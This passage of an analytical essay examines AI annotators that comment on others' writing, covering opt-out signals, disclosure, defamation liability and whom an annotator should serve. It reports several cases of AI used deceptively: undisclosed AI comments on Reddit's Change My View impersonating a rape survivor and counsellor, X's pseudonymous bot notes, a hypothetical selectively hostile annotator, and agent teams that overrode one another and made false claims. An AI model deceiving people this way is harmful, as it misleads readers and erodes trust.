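The services of 1999 to 2016, apart from Smart Tags, depended on people willing to write annotations. This protected obscure authors, because few strangers cared enough to annotate their work. An AI annotator can mark every page it finds, including a diary with a dozen readers. A correction there does very little good, but the author still has to read it, worry about it and perhaps answer it.

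Automation also removes some of what made Genius unpleasant. The person who first annotated Dawson's post had just quarrelled with her. When a program applies the same rule to every page, grudges play no part, and the answer to Massey's question about why one writer was chosen is simply that the rule applies to everyone. That is no longer true if a requester picks the target, as users do when they call Grok under a post.

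Respecting a refusal has also become easier. In 2016 a Genius user would have had to search a blog to find out what its owner wanted. Software that already reads the whole page can check for a refusal at the same time, and a language model can interpret one written in plain English, so a deployer can no longer say that checking would be impractical.

Together these changes strengthen an author's case against one kind of annotation, the unrequested public comment on a private person's writing about their own life. They do not help an author who objects to a reader's private question in a side panel, and even Watters described herself as a fan of marginalia. Nor do they give a government or a company a stronger reason to refuse.

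Gross's complaint about Smart Tags also becomes more pressing. In 2001, a website owner had to add one line of code to opt out of one company's tags. With hundreds of annotators, each with its own opt-out, no author could keep up. A right to refuse is only practical if they all recognise a common signal.

### What refusal signals can express

The oldest signal is robots.txt, a text file in which a website lists the pages that all crawlers, or specific named ones, should not fetch. Most search engines honour it voluntarily, but Genius did not, according to IndieWeb's *Genius*. The file covers only fetching, so a site cannot use it to allow indexing of a page but forbid annotation. It also has no effect on an assistant that reads a page already open in someone's browser. Companies that regard an assistant's fetch as the reader's own visit see little reason to consult a file meant for crawlers.

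Cloudflare's content signals, introduced in September 2025, let a site owner state in robots.txt how a page may be used after it is fetched. The owner can allow or refuse three uses: search, training AI models, and "ai-input", which means feeding the page into a model to produce an answer. Annotation would ordinarily count as ai-input. But an owner who refuses ai-input also refuses AI search answers that might bring readers to the site, and the signal doesn't distinguish a private explanation from a public rebuttal. Like robots.txt, it expresses a preference but doesn't block anyone.

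The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, has been trying to agree on a more general vocabulary. It set up its AI Preferences group in January 2025 and hoped to finish by September. The group's chairs reported in IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025) that the final call for comments went badly. Open Future's *IETF AI Preferences vocabulary* (2025) describes a long-running dispute over whether to include a broad category for the use of AI on content. That category would probably have covered annotation.

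In November 2025 the group discussed terms such as "foundation model production", "search" and "AI output", and was effectively "back to square one", according to the record of an IETF meeting. "AI output" comes closest to annotation, but it would also cover many things unrelated to commenting on an author's work. By March 2026 the group had removed many of the contentious terms from the vocabulary, its chair told an IETF (2026) session. An April draft, *AI Preference Vocabulary* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), carried a warning that its contents did not reflect consensus. The group plans no means of enforcement and compares its work to robots.txt, according to the notes of another IETF meeting.

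| Signal | What a site can refuse | Does it cover annotation? |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Smart Tags code (2001) | Smart Tags on a page | Yes, but only Microsoft's |
| robots.txt | Fetching by crawlers | Only if the annotator sends a crawler that obeys |
| Cloudflare's content signals | Search, AI training, input to AI models | Yes, along with AI answers of every kind |
| IETF vocabulary (2025–26 drafts) | Still in dispute | No category of its own |

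No signal in use today is as specific to annotation as Microsoft's line of code was 25 years ago, though people have suggested better ones. Whaley imagined a file called annotate.txt, in which an author might decline comments but welcome corrections of typos, or accept overlays but not proxied copies. His colleague Jon Udell proposed a tag that would direct annotators to another address where the author preferred to have the discussion. Such a format would be easy to write, but a deployer gains nothing by obeying it and may annoy the requester.

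Also, whoever runs the website controls all these signals. A columnist cannot edit the newspaper's robots.txt file, and a Kindle author could not opt out of Amazon's reading assistant even through the publisher.

ICML gave authors more say than most conferences. Its 2026 rules divided reviewers into those who could use AI for limited purposes and those who could not use it at all, and the organisers considered authors' demands when assigning reviewers. An author's refusal of AI had force because the reviewers had agreed beforehand not to use it, and many had their own papers under review at the same conference.

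## Whose name goes on an annotation, and who answers for errors?

Authors cannot refuse, answer or sue an annotator unless they can find out who runs it. Readers need much the same information to decide how much to trust its annotations, but few provide all of it.

### What a reader needs to know

A reader who comes across an annotation should be able to find out six things:

- Whether an AI wrote it.
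- Which model wrote it, since error rates vary from one version to the next.
- Who runs the annotator, because the operator may have a stake in the subject.
- Who asked for this particular annotation, and so may have shaped the question.
- What sources the annotator used.
- Where the author's words end and the annotation begins.

| | AI note on X | Grok's reply | OpenErrata | Los Angeles Times Insights |
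|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrote it | On the rating form and detail page | Clear from the account name | Yes | Yes |
| Model | Not given with the note | Product name | In the developer's announcements | Names of the suppliers |
| Operator | Often only a pseudonym | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Requester | Unnamed users | Visible in the thread | An earlier user | The newspaper |
| Sources | Yes | In about 30% of replies | Yes | Yes, but of uneven quality |
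| Boundary | Separate box under the post | Separate reply | Underlining, with a pop-up box | Panel at the bottom of the page |

All four products make the boundary fairly clear. The notes on X do worst at identifying the operator and the model, and their AI label is easy to miss. According to Indicator, when X announced AI writers in July 2025, it promised to label them clearly and tie each to its own account. Raters see the label on their form, and Miller and colleagues report that it also appears on the note's detail page, but someone who reads the note under a post may never open that page.

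X applies the label only to notes that arrive through the interface for AI writers, so a volunteer who pastes in a paragraph from ChatGPT can avoid it. Columbia Journalism Review pointed to a bot with the alias Hilarious Ridge Hoopoe that had written more than 50,000 notes in a year outside that interface.

R Street found at least one link in every AI note, compared with 87.8% of human notes. But the bot can only link to pages it can open, and those may not be the best evidence. DiResta found that state and local government websites often block automated visitors. If an election official explains an incident on Facebook, people can read the explanation, but the bot may not be able to retrieve it. In that case, the bot has to wait for a journalist or fact-checker to repeat the information elsewhere and cite them instead.

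A developer can be much more open than X requires. In *Watching a bot attempt to fact-check*, Mahadevan publishes every note the bot has submitted, along with its recent refusals and the reasons for them. An earlier version invented links, so the program now discards any note containing a web address the model wrote itself and cites only addresses from search results. A log of refusals is especially useful to authors because it can show that the bot looked at a post and found no case against it.

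### Birds that turned out to be X

X gives every Community Notes contributor a bird-themed alias. The bot that misdated MSNBC's protest footage went by Zesty Walnut Grackle. Contributors cannot add their background or motives to their profiles. Indicator found that the most active contributor had ties to a security startup, Web3 Antivirus, which used an automated process to post notes about cryptocurrency scams. Its founder, Alex Dulub, said the company wanted to help users and make up for X's limited response to such scams.

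The warnings may well have been useful, but the company makes a browser extension that detects scams. R Street found the company's website among the sources that human notes cited most, so many of those "human" notes were probably automated notes promoting the company's own product. Readers who saw only the writer's bird-name alias could not have known this.

X itself turned out to be the largest operator behind the pseudonyms. Using data up to March 2026, R Street still described the operators and their models as unknown. It warned that a few of them could introduce a consistent bias, and suggested that X reward or require openness. In May, Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, told Indicator that "people clearly value notes from AI writers". The article credited the notes to hobbyists and researchers. That autumn, a paper Coleman co-wrote revealed that X ran the bots behind most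 of the published notes. DiResta and two colleagues wrote that X had "ended up reclaiming much of" the power that Community Notes was supposed to give users.

X now lists its accounts in the system's public code, so readers can check whether X wrote a note, but few will search a code repository to do so.

X has long defended aliases on the grounds that they protect volunteers from retaliation and make it easier for them to contradict their own side. This is a good reason for a volunteer who corrects election rumours to use an alias, but a poor one for a company that runs six accounts and owns the platform.

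Readers could still judge an alias by its record if it always stood for the same writer. But Miller and colleagues acknowledge that AI writers can change over time, run several accounts and combine different methods in one account. A good record is weak evidence about the next note if the developer has since switched models. X could display the model and the type of operator, such as "X", "a company" or "an individual", without naming private people. Some developers already disclose more. DiResta writes under her own name, and nathanpmyoung has published an account of his career and his plans for his bot.

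### Advice the experts never gave

Expert Review, a feature of the writing software Grammarly, let paying users paste in their work and get AI-written comments "inspired" by writers and academics. It displayed these people's names, though they had no part in it. Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics’ identities* mentions Stephen King, Neil deGrasse Tyson and Steven Pinker, as well as much more obscure academics, some of them dead. None appears to have given permission.

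Julia Angwin, an investigative journalist in New York, learned from another journalist's reporting that the tool used her name. *Grammarly Sued Over Feature Touting Unwitting 'Expert' Feedback* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that she filed a proposed class action against Grammarly's owner, Superhuman, on 11 March 2026. Grammarly withdrew the feature. According to Legal Reader, Angwin was appalled that her name might be "giving people terrible advice".

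The user whose text the tool annotated had requested the comments, and so had no complaint about consent. The injured party was a third person whose reputation made the comments look more authoritative. *Grammarly Lawsuit Alleges Software Uses Names of Journalists, Authors* quotes the complaint's objection that Grammarly used the experts' published work to "craft writing advice that these experts did not give".

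Angwin's claims rely mainly on the right of publicity, which lets people control the commercial use of their names. Top Class Actions (2026) lists claims under California and New York law, and one for unjust enrichment. These suit her better than a defamation claim would, because she does not have to prove that any comment was false or harmed her reputation. Selling advice under her name without asking her would be a problem even if the advice were excellent.

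Superhuman could have avoided most of this by having its software cite what the experts had published. Users can check a comment against the passage it cites from a writer's book, but no one, except perhaps the writer, can check a prediction of what the writer would say about a particular essay.

### Undisclosed replies on Change My View

On the Reddit forum Change My View, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written replies there from dozens of accounts, without any disclosure. Willison describes the experiment in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*.

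The researchers were concerned that malicious actors could use AI to manipulate public opinion, and they wanted to measure how persuasive it was outside a laboratory. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), their extended abstract, calls the work a large-scale field experiment. Users of the forum award a "delta" to comments that change their minds. According to The Decoder, the accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas, about one for every 13 comments. The researchers' draft described the AI replies as three to six times as persuasive as human ones.

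They also wrote that users "never raised concerns" that an AI might have written the comments, according to Live Science. Few people objected at the time, though some may have been suspicious. The forum's rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments, and its moderators learned of the experiment only after it had ended. The moderators reported that some accounts had posed as people with relevant experience, including a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor, so readers who gave weight to that experience were relying on something made up.

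404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that Reddit was considering legal action. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "improper and highly unethical". The university said it was investigating and that the researchers would not publish the results. The researchers had left their names off the draft.

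The researchers checked each comment for harmful content before posting it, and they argued that telling people about the AI would have spoiled the experiment. They are probably right, since people may respond differently when they know they are debating a machine, but this also shows why disclosure matters to participants. People who post on Change My View have asked to be contradicted, so they can hardly object to disagreement. But they agreed to spend time on other people's arguments, and many would not have spent it on a program collecting data.

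### Whom readers blame

An annotator's mistake can damage the reputation of the news organisation it cites as well as the author it contradicts. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, coordinated a BBC-led study in which journalists from 22 broadcasters rated the answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. The EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) reports that 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem. The most common problem was sourcing, which had serious faults in 31% of answers.

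In one example, Gemini answered a question about Elon Musk by citing a satirical item on Radio France, but linked to a video from The Telegraph. That answer could have led a reader to think worse of both news organisations, though neither had made the mistake. The AI companies have since replaced the models in the study, so its error rates are weak evidence about current products.

Ponsford (2025), in *AI companies steal publisher traffic then undermine trust by getting answers wrong*, also reports a BBC survey of 2,000 people in the United Kingdom:

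| View | Share of UK adults |
|---|---|
| AI providers should ensure that answers are accurate | 36% |
| Government or regulators should set and enforce rules | 31% |
| News providers should carry responsibility for content associated with their name | 23% |
| The news source should be held responsible for errors in AI-generated news | 35% |

The last two rows express similar views but differ by 12 points, so the result evidently depends on the question's wording. Even at the lower figure, almost a quarter of people would hold a news organisation responsible for text it neither wrote nor approved. The BBC did not ask about authors whose work carries an AI annotation, but those authors have a similar problem when the annotation appears on the same page as their name.

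Disclosing that an AI wrote something can lower trust whether or not the text is accurate. In a 2024 study of almost 5,000 people in the United States and Britain, Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi found that an "AI-generated" label made headlines seem less accurate, even when they were true or a person had written them. Readers tended to assume that AI had produced the whole article without help. A label that explains what the AI did, and whether a person checked it, might therefore lower trust in an accurate annotation less than a bare "AI" label would.

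Naming a particular product has a different effect, because readers may have opinions about its owner. In the experiment with Grok's fact-checks, Republicans and Democrats responded differently when they knew Grok had written them. The name also tells readers which company chose the sources and instructions, which they might not learn if a deployer left it out to reach more people. X could test whether a fuller label on its notes changes their effect.

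### When a verdict counts as opinion

Liability depends on the law, not on whom the public blames. In the United States, someone who sues for defamation usually has to show that the defendant made a false statement of fact about them to someone else, was at fault and harmed their reputation. Most mistaken annotations will not meet this test. For example, a note that wrongly corrects a date in an article hardly suggests that the article's author is dishonest.

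A lawsuit over a verdict such as "misleading" may also fail because the court treats the verdict as opinion. In 2021 the journalist John Stossel sued Meta and the fact-checkers behind labels that Facebook had put on two of his videos about climate and the environment. One video was labelled "missing context", with a link to a fact-check of a claim that Stossel said he had never made. The other was labelled "partly false". A federal court in California dismissed the case in October 2022, holding that the labels were protected opinion. It reasoned that calling a process fact-checking does not turn every resulting judgment into a statement of fact. The decision does not bind other courts.

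An AI annotator's vague labels will probably get similar protection. But the US Supreme Court held in *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990) that a writer cannot escape liability by presenting a false factual claim as an opinion. "This footage is from 2017", as the bot claimed about MSNBC's video, is a factual claim that anyone with the right evidence can test, whereas "This clip lacks context" is a judgment about what viewers need to know.

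Links to sources can help the deployer as well as the reader. A court is more likely to treat a conclusion as opinion if the annotation sets out the facts behind it and those facts are correct. But if the sources don't support the conclusion, they may help the author show that the deployer was careless.

### When the AI states a false fact

OpenAI won the first important American ruling on defamation by a chatbot. Frederick Riehl, the editor of a website about guns, asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit, and its answer included an invented accusation that the radio host Mark Walters had embezzled money from a gun-rights organisation. Riehl had seen warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong, soon found that the accusation was false and did not publish it. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia.

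In May 2025 the court ruled for OpenAI without a trial, for several separate reasons. A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact. Walters had not shown that OpenAI was negligent. Nor had he shown that it knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth, as a public figure must. He had also suffered no loss. The warnings helped OpenAI, but so did having only one reader, who was sceptical.

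Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, has a stronger case on its facts than Walters because it can point to readers who believed a false statement and to lost business. Its sales staff noticed cancelled contracts in late 2024. According to its complaint, former customers had seen a claim on Google that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. No government had ever sued it. Wolf River sued Google in a state court in March 2025, and the case was still pending at the end of the year. PPC Land counted it as one of at least six AI defamation cases filed in the United States in two years.

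PPC Land's *A German judge just made Google responsible for what its AI says* reports on a later, similar case. On 28 May 2026, the Munich Regional Court held Google directly liable for AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, after they falsely linked two Munich publishers to scams. Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges rejected this and called the overview "a self-contained statement", as Connor reported for Deutsche Welle.

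The court based its reasoning on what the software had added. PPC Land describes answers with sections on the "characteristics of the alleged fraud scheme" and on what readers could do about it. Google's system had combined material from several sources into a structure that none of them contained. ASIS International explains that search engines usually have some protection when they only direct people to pages they do not control. But the court saw the overview as Google's own answer.

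After the publishers also sent Google a formal warning, a search on 10 February 2026 still produced much the same accusations. The court ordered Google to stop spreading them or face fines of up to €250,000 per violation. The ruling is preliminary, according to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026), and Google said it would appeal.

The German and Georgian rulings seem to disagree about warnings, but they also involved different remedies. Walters wanted damages, so he had to prove fault, while the publishers wanted an injunction, which a German court can grant without finding the defendant careless. The German remedy is more useful to an author who mainly wants a false annotation removed. In both countries it makes sense to write to the deployer first, because a company that leaves a false statement up after being clearly told about it will find it harder to plead ignorance.

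### Does platform immunity cover the platform's own AI?

American law gives online services strong protection from claims over other people's words. Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, a court may not treat a service as the publisher of information that "another information content provider" supplied. That term includes anyone who is even partly responsible for creating the information. If a volunteer's note defames an author, the author can sue the volunteer but normally not X.

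An independent bot's note probably falls under the same rule. The bot's developer chose the prompts and submitted the text, so X can say that someone else provided it. The developer has no such defence for what the bot itself wrote.

This argument is much weaker for the Community Writer, because X built it and submits the notes under its own accounts. Raters and requesters influence those notes but do not write them. The same difficulty applies to Grok's replies, because the company behind them created the model that wrote them.

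American courts have barely tested whether the immunity covers text written by a service's own AI. OpenAI did not rely on it against Walters. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested at a 2023 Supreme Court hearing that it would not protect AI that generates new content, and the law's two original sponsors have said they did not intend it to. Supporters of immunity answer that a model assembles its output from other people's writing and a user's prompt, much as a search engine produces snippets and suggested queries. This comparison works best for a close summary of a single page and fails when the model invents an accusation, because then no one else supplied the defamatory part.

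Section 230 also protects users who pass on someone else's words, so a requester who shares Grok's reply unchanged is probably safe. But a requester who adds "this proves he is a fraud" is the source of that statement and may have to defend it.

### What the EU requires deployers to disclose

The disclosure rules in Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act have applied since 2 August 2026, although providers of existing systems got more time to add machine-readable marks to their output. Chatbot providers must design their systems so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Deployers that publish AI-written text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that an AI wrote it.

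The second duty doesn't require a deployer to disclose the AI if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation takes editorial responsibility for publishing it. European newspapers can therefore either label an AI annotation or have an editor take responsibility for it. Editors did not review the output of the Los Angeles Times tool, so it would have needed the label.

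DiResta approves each of her bot's drafts and could probably use the exception in Europe if she also accepted editorial responsibility. X would find this harder because, although raters review its notes, the exception requires someone to take responsibility, and X insists that users, not the company, decide what to show. The rule may not cover private developers, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI in a personal, non-professional activity.

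Even full compliance with Article 50 would give readers only the first of the six facts they need. A newspaper could disclose that an AI wrote an annotation without naming the model, its supplier or the person who asked for it.

### Answering for an annotator without commanding it

In ordinary agency law, control and liability often go together. An employer directs an employee's work and usually has to pay when the employee injures someone while doing it. An author harmed by an annotation cannot sue the software, so a court looks for the people who published the statement or failed to take reasonable care. They may not be the people whose instructions the software followed.

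Suppose a requester tells a chatbot to be blunt about a stranger's article, and the chatbot invents a criminal conviction for the stranger. The requester asked for the blunt tone but not for the false claim. The company that runs the chatbot is the more natural defendant, because it built the system and displayed the result. The requester might share the blame if they had deliberately coaxed the chatbot into making the accusation and then spread it.

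With a publisher's tool, the supplier's model writes the annotation and the publisher shows it to readers, so an author may have claims against both. The contract between supplier and publisher may determine which of them eventually pays, but it does not limit the claims of an author who never signed it. Similarly, terms of service that make users responsible for a chatbot's output can shift the cost from the company to the person who requested the annotation, but they cannot take away the claim of an author who never agreed to them.

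The maker of the underlying model may be hard to hold liable for a particular sentence, even though it has the most authority over the model. OpenAI's rules, for example, override its customers' instructions, but when a customer's annotator defames someone, OpenAI can argue that the customer chose the task and published the answer.

The opposite can happen with an independent bot on X. The developer may be a student with no money, while X earns revenue from the page and probably has immunity. The developer is then both the principal and the person who has to answer for errors, but the author sees only the bot's name. Before suing, the author may have to ask a court to make X identify the developer.

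## What should decide when deployer, reader and author want different things?

Suppose a newspaper runs an AI annotator on its opinion pages. A freelance contributor writes a column arguing that the city should allow more homes near railway stations, and mentions in passing that a typical flat rents for $1,800 a month. That was the latest official figure when the contributor sent in the column, but a new release puts it at $1,950. The argument doesn't depend on the difference. The annotator could publish any of these:

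- A rebuttal, which opens with "This column relies on a wrong figure", gives the new one and adds two objections to building more homes.
- An update, which gives the new figure with its source and explains that the old one was correct until last month. It appears at once, but nobody tells the contributor and there is no space for a reply.
- An exchange, which has the same text as the update. The contributor sees it first and has a day to answer, and the answer appears below it.

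Here is how much each party might like them, out of 10:

| | Newspaper (deployer) | Reader | Contributor (author) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuttal | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| Update | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| Exchange | 3 | 7 | 9 |

The newspaper likes the rebuttal because arguments attract visitors, and dislikes the exchange because it takes up staff time. Readers learn most from the update, and the exchange makes them wait a day for it. One person's 5 may not mean the same as another's, but the numbers are good enough to compare four ways of choosing.

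### Obey the deployer, within limits

The simplest answer is that the annotator does what its deployer wants unless a fixed rule forbids it, which is roughly how OpenAI ranks a developer's instructions below its own root rules. The newspaper would then get its rebuttal. Calling a number "wrong" when it was right last month is harsh, but a rule against false statements would probably allow it.

The case for letting the deployer decide rests on accountability. The deployer pays for the annotator, can switch it off, and is the party an author would normally complain to or sue. The deployer can only answer for software that follows its instructions. An annotator that followed its own ideas about fairness would apply them to thousands of authors, none of whom chose it, and the deployer might struggle to explain the results.

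The answer works least well when a deployer is hostile to the author but never asks for a lie. Suppose a company that sells food supplements offers a browser extension for checking health claims. It instructs the annotator to attach every true criticism it can find to articles that are sceptical of supplements, and to leave favourable articles alone. Each note is accurate and has a source, so the notes break no rule against falsehood. The selection is unfair, but nobody could detect that by reading one note.

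A broader rule, such as "treat authors fairly", would cover this case, but someone would still have to decide what it means for each article. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, argues that general principles rarely settle how they apply, citing research on people's comparisons of AI answers against a list of principles. In a substantial portion of cases, the principles conflicted or favoured neither answer. Razeghi also warns that some failures appear only in a model's responses once it is in use. An auditor who tested the supplement company's annotator on a standard set of articles could easily miss how it treats the company's critics.

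### Act for the reader

A fiduciary, such as a trustee or a lawyer, has a legal duty of loyalty and care to someone who depends on them. In *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, Benthall and Shekman (2023) set out how to design software that meets such duties. They say the law imposes these duties because the person being served is vulnerable to a fiduciary who knows more and has power over their affairs, and because no contract could list in advance everything the fiduciary should do. Both reasons apply to readers of annotations, who can't check every source and usually can't see the annotator's instructions.

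Benthall and Shekman describe a medical AI that serves its patients' best interests but is more obedient to the staff who operate it through a separate interface. Benthall and Shekman count the patients as its principals, but not the staff. This usage is looser than the working definition of a principal, which also requires the power to instruct, but the example shows how an annotator could take commands from a newspaper and still put readers first.

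Courts have understood loyalty either as obedience, where the fiduciary follows the person's directions, or as serving the person's best interests, where it uses its own judgment on their behalf. Benthall and Shekman prefer the best-interests model for AI. The difference matters because readers' behaviour is a poor guide to their interests. Benthall and Shekman imagine a social media company that defends an addictive product by saying that people's use of it showed their interest, and they suggest that a court could call this negligent. A newspaper likewise could not cite clicks as proof that the rebuttal serves readers, and a reader's fiduciary would choose the update.

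Loyalty to readers would also serve authors fairly well, since most duties to authors also protect readers. But information that is useful to readers can harm the author. Suppose a blogger gives advice on living with depression, and the annotator finds an old public record showing that the blogger once spent time in a psychiatric hospital. Some readers would want to know this before trusting the advice, and loyalty to readers gives the annotator no reason to leave it out.

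Human fiduciaries face similar limits from outside the relationship. A lawyer may not steal documents for a client, and Benthall and Shekman note that company directors owe loyalty to shareholders but must still obey the law. A reader's fiduciary would therefore also need rules to protect authors that don't derive from its loyalty to the reader.

Another option is to give the author an AI advocate too and let the two advocates argue, but a recent experiment gives some reason for caution. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single AI agent serving several users with a team in which each agent served one user. The teams produced worse results for the group in every setting, even when the agents could talk to one another. In a test with personal assistants, the single agent fulfilled a targeted request about twice as often as the team. Agents in teams stalled,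 overrode one another's actions and made false claims. However, they were sharing resources such as calendars and budgets. Opposing advocates may be more useful in a dispute about facts, where each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

### Let a fair procedure decide

A third possibility is to have no single principal and let the people concerned settle the matter by a procedure they all consider fair. The philosopher Iason Gabriel has argued for something similar for AI in general. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) holds that the main task is to find fair principles that people can endorse on reflection despite their different moral beliefs, rather than the true ones. A later report he led, *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), objects that developers often choose a model's principles privately, and recommends public deliberation that includes the communities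 the technology affects most.

This answer is attractive because nobody judges their own case. Neither the newspaper nor the contributor decides whether the newspaper's rebuttal is fair to the contributor. One simple procedure is approval voting, in which each party accepts or rejects every option. If each party accepts any option it scores at 5 or more, the update gets three votes, while the rebuttal and the exchange get two each. The closest method in use is X's bridging algorithm, which selects for approval from people who usually disagree.

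Any such procedure depends on people saying what they really want. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) presents a mathematical model of this problem, in which one robot serves several people. The robot tries to maximise the sum of their payoffs, which it has to work out from what they do. A person who has the robot to themselves gains by being open with it, but when several people share it, each can gain by exaggerating.

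The newspaper's annotator would have this problem if it added up the scores. Honest scores total 19 for the exchange, 18 for the update and 15 for the rebuttal, so the exchange wins. But the newspaper, which prefers the update, could score the exchange at 0 instead of its honest 3. The exchange would drop to 16 and the update would win. The contributor could respond by scoring the update at 0, and the exchange would win again, with 16 to the rebuttal's 15. By then the annotator could learn very little from the scores about what either side wanted.

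A better scoring rule would not solve this completely. Fickinger and colleagues apply a theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard. If a procedure involves no chance, can lead to three or more outcomes, and gives everyone a best strategy whatever the others do, then one person must be a dictator. Approval voting has a similar problem, because if the newspaper refused to approve the update, all three annotations would tie with two votes each.

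A follow-up by Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) shows that people have less reason to mislead the robot when their own actions have consequences for them. In a vote among three people with three options, a third of the possible preferences gave a voter some reason to be insincere, but only a ninth did when voters also had to live with the option they had personally chosen. The same paper discusses Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Pranksters taught it to make racist remarks within a day, and they faced no consequences for feeding it extreme messages.

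People who vote on a single annotation of a stranger's work are in a similar position, because they lose nothing by voting dishonestly. They have more at stake in a general rule. A columnist who helps decide whether annotators must notify authors is sometimes an author and sometimes a reader, so she has reason to want a rule that works for both. This suggests using the procedure to choose rules in advance and leaving individual annotations to the annotator.

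It would also help with the hardest case for this answer, an accurate author whom almost nobody believes. If people on all sides accept a false correction of that author's work, the procedure has worked perfectly and still produced the wrong result, because a vote can fairly settle how annotators should behave but not a fact such as what the rent was.

### Serve someone, with duties to the author as constraints

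The remaining answer is that the annotator serves its deployer or its readers, but may choose only among annotations that respect its duties to the author, such as having evidence, keeping a sense of proportion and allowing a reply. This rules out the rebuttal, because it treats a small slip as a reason to doubt the whole column. It also rules out the update, because nobody tells the contributor about it or gives them a chance to reply. Only the exchange is allowed, even though the newspaper likes it least.

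An editor who had to accept this result would quickly think of a fourth option, which is to make the update, automatically notify the contributor and leave space for a reply. This would cost the newspaper very little.

It may seem that an annotator could protect authors just as well by giving their interests some weight. The two methods work differently:

- With weights, choose the annotation with the highest total of deployer's score + reader's score + (*w* × author's score).
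- With constraints, discard every annotation that breaches a duty to the author, then choose the one that scores highest with the deployer or the reader.

Under the first method, the choice depends on *w*, the weight on the author's interests. The rebuttal scores 14 + *w*, the update 13 + 5*w* and the exchange 10 + 9*w*. The rebuttal therefore scores highest if *w* is below 0.25, the update if *w* is between 0.25 and 0.75, and the exchange if *w* is above 0.75. Nobody knows the right value, and in practice the deployer would choose it.

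The number of readers also matters. If the column has 10,000 readers and the annotator counts each of them, their one-point preference for the update over the exchange adds up to 10,000 points, compared with 4 for the contributor's preference for the exchange. With a large enough audience, the author's interests stop affecting the choice, even though a large audience also makes an unfair annotation more damaging. One could raise the author's score as the audience grows, but a big enough benefit to others could still outweigh it, whereas a constraint holds regardless of audience size.

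A constraint is also different from a guaranteed minimum score for the author. A columnist who invented a source would probably score every honest annotation at 0, so a rule that the author must give at least 5 would let them block any annotation that exposed the invention. A duty to have evidence wouldn't let them do this, because an annotator who has the evidence has met the duty, however the author feels about the annotation.

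*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* offers some support for this approach. It considers four parties: the AI system, its user, its developer and society, which would include an author who is neither user nor developer. An assistant is misaligned if it disproportionately favours one of them at another's expense, for example by helping its user to dominate other people. The report allows an assistant to be somewhat partial to its user, but suggests that weighing interests may not always be the right way to settle conflicts between people, because people also have rights. Its main example is privacy. On that view, the annotator should leave out the blogger's hospital stay, however many readers want to know about it.

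Constraints cause trouble in emergencies, when waiting for the author's reply would leave readers in danger. Urgent cases could be exempt, but each exception requires judgment, and a rule with enough exceptions becomes just another consideration to weigh against others. It helps to separate the duty to state the author's claim correctly, which can be absolute because it takes nothing from readers, from the duty to wait, which can give way.

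If the deployer writes the constraints, it can delete them when they become inconvenient, and the author has no power to object. The company that makes the model could instead impose them on all its customers, or a legislature could. A fair procedure would suit the task of writing them, since they would be general rules for people who may find themselves on either side.

### When the deployer has several paymasters

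A company that runs an annotator usually has to please advertisers, subscribers and business customers at once, but all four answers treat the deployer as if it wanted one thing. Economists use the term "common agency" for situations like the company's, where one agent serves several principals. In the model Bernheim and Whinston analysed in *Common Agency* (1986), each principal offers the agent payments based on results, because the principals can't see what the agent does.

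Principals may share an agent by choice, as when several manufacturers use one broker, or because the agent's decision affects them all, as when a state and the federal government tax the same firm. Bernheim and Whinston found that whatever the agent does, the principals get it done at the lowest possible total cost, but it is often not the best action for them as a group. Without cooperating, they reach the best result only in special cases, such as when the agent doesn't mind taking risks or has no preference among the actions.

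Part of the problem is that the principals rely on one another to pay for the agent's effort. Say three newspapers share an annotation supplier, and better source checking would cost $60,000 a year and be worth $30,000 to each newspaper. The total benefit would be $90,000, so together they should pay for it. But in the model, each newspaper in effect compares only its own $30,000 benefit with the full $60,000 cost. The supplier therefore gets too little money for checking, and authors at all three newspapers put up with the mistakes.

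Bernheim and Whinston suggest an intermediary that would receive the newspapers' offers and be the only one to deal with the supplier. This works only if the newspapers can't also make private arrangements with the supplier. An industry body that commissioned checking for all its members might come close to such an intermediary.

But "best" in this model means best for those who pay. Three newspapers could cooperate perfectly and still agree on an annotator that treats contributors badly, because a contributor who offers no money isn't counted. In a companion article, Bernheim and Whinston (1986) observe that anyone affected by a government policy has a reason to try to influence the policymaker. An author could likewise try to bid for an annotator's favour, with risks already seen at credit rating agencies.

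### Credit ratings that nobody requested

A credit rating agency grades borrowers on how likely they are to repay their debts. The borrower usually requests and pays for the rating, but agencies sometimes publish ratings that the borrower never requested. A borrower rated this way is in much the same position as an author whose work an AI annotates.

Unsolicited ratings tend to be lower than requested ones. *Solicited versus Unsolicited Ratings* (Gibert, 2020) describes several studies of this gap. Poon and Firth examined international banks that the agency Fitch had rated in 2002 and found that the banks' finances did not explain the gap. There are two main explanations. Agencies may be harsher to borrowers who don't pay, perhaps to persuade them to start paying. Or strong borrowers may request ratings because they expect good ones, which would leave mostly weaker borrowers with unsolicited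 ratings and make the lower ratings fair.

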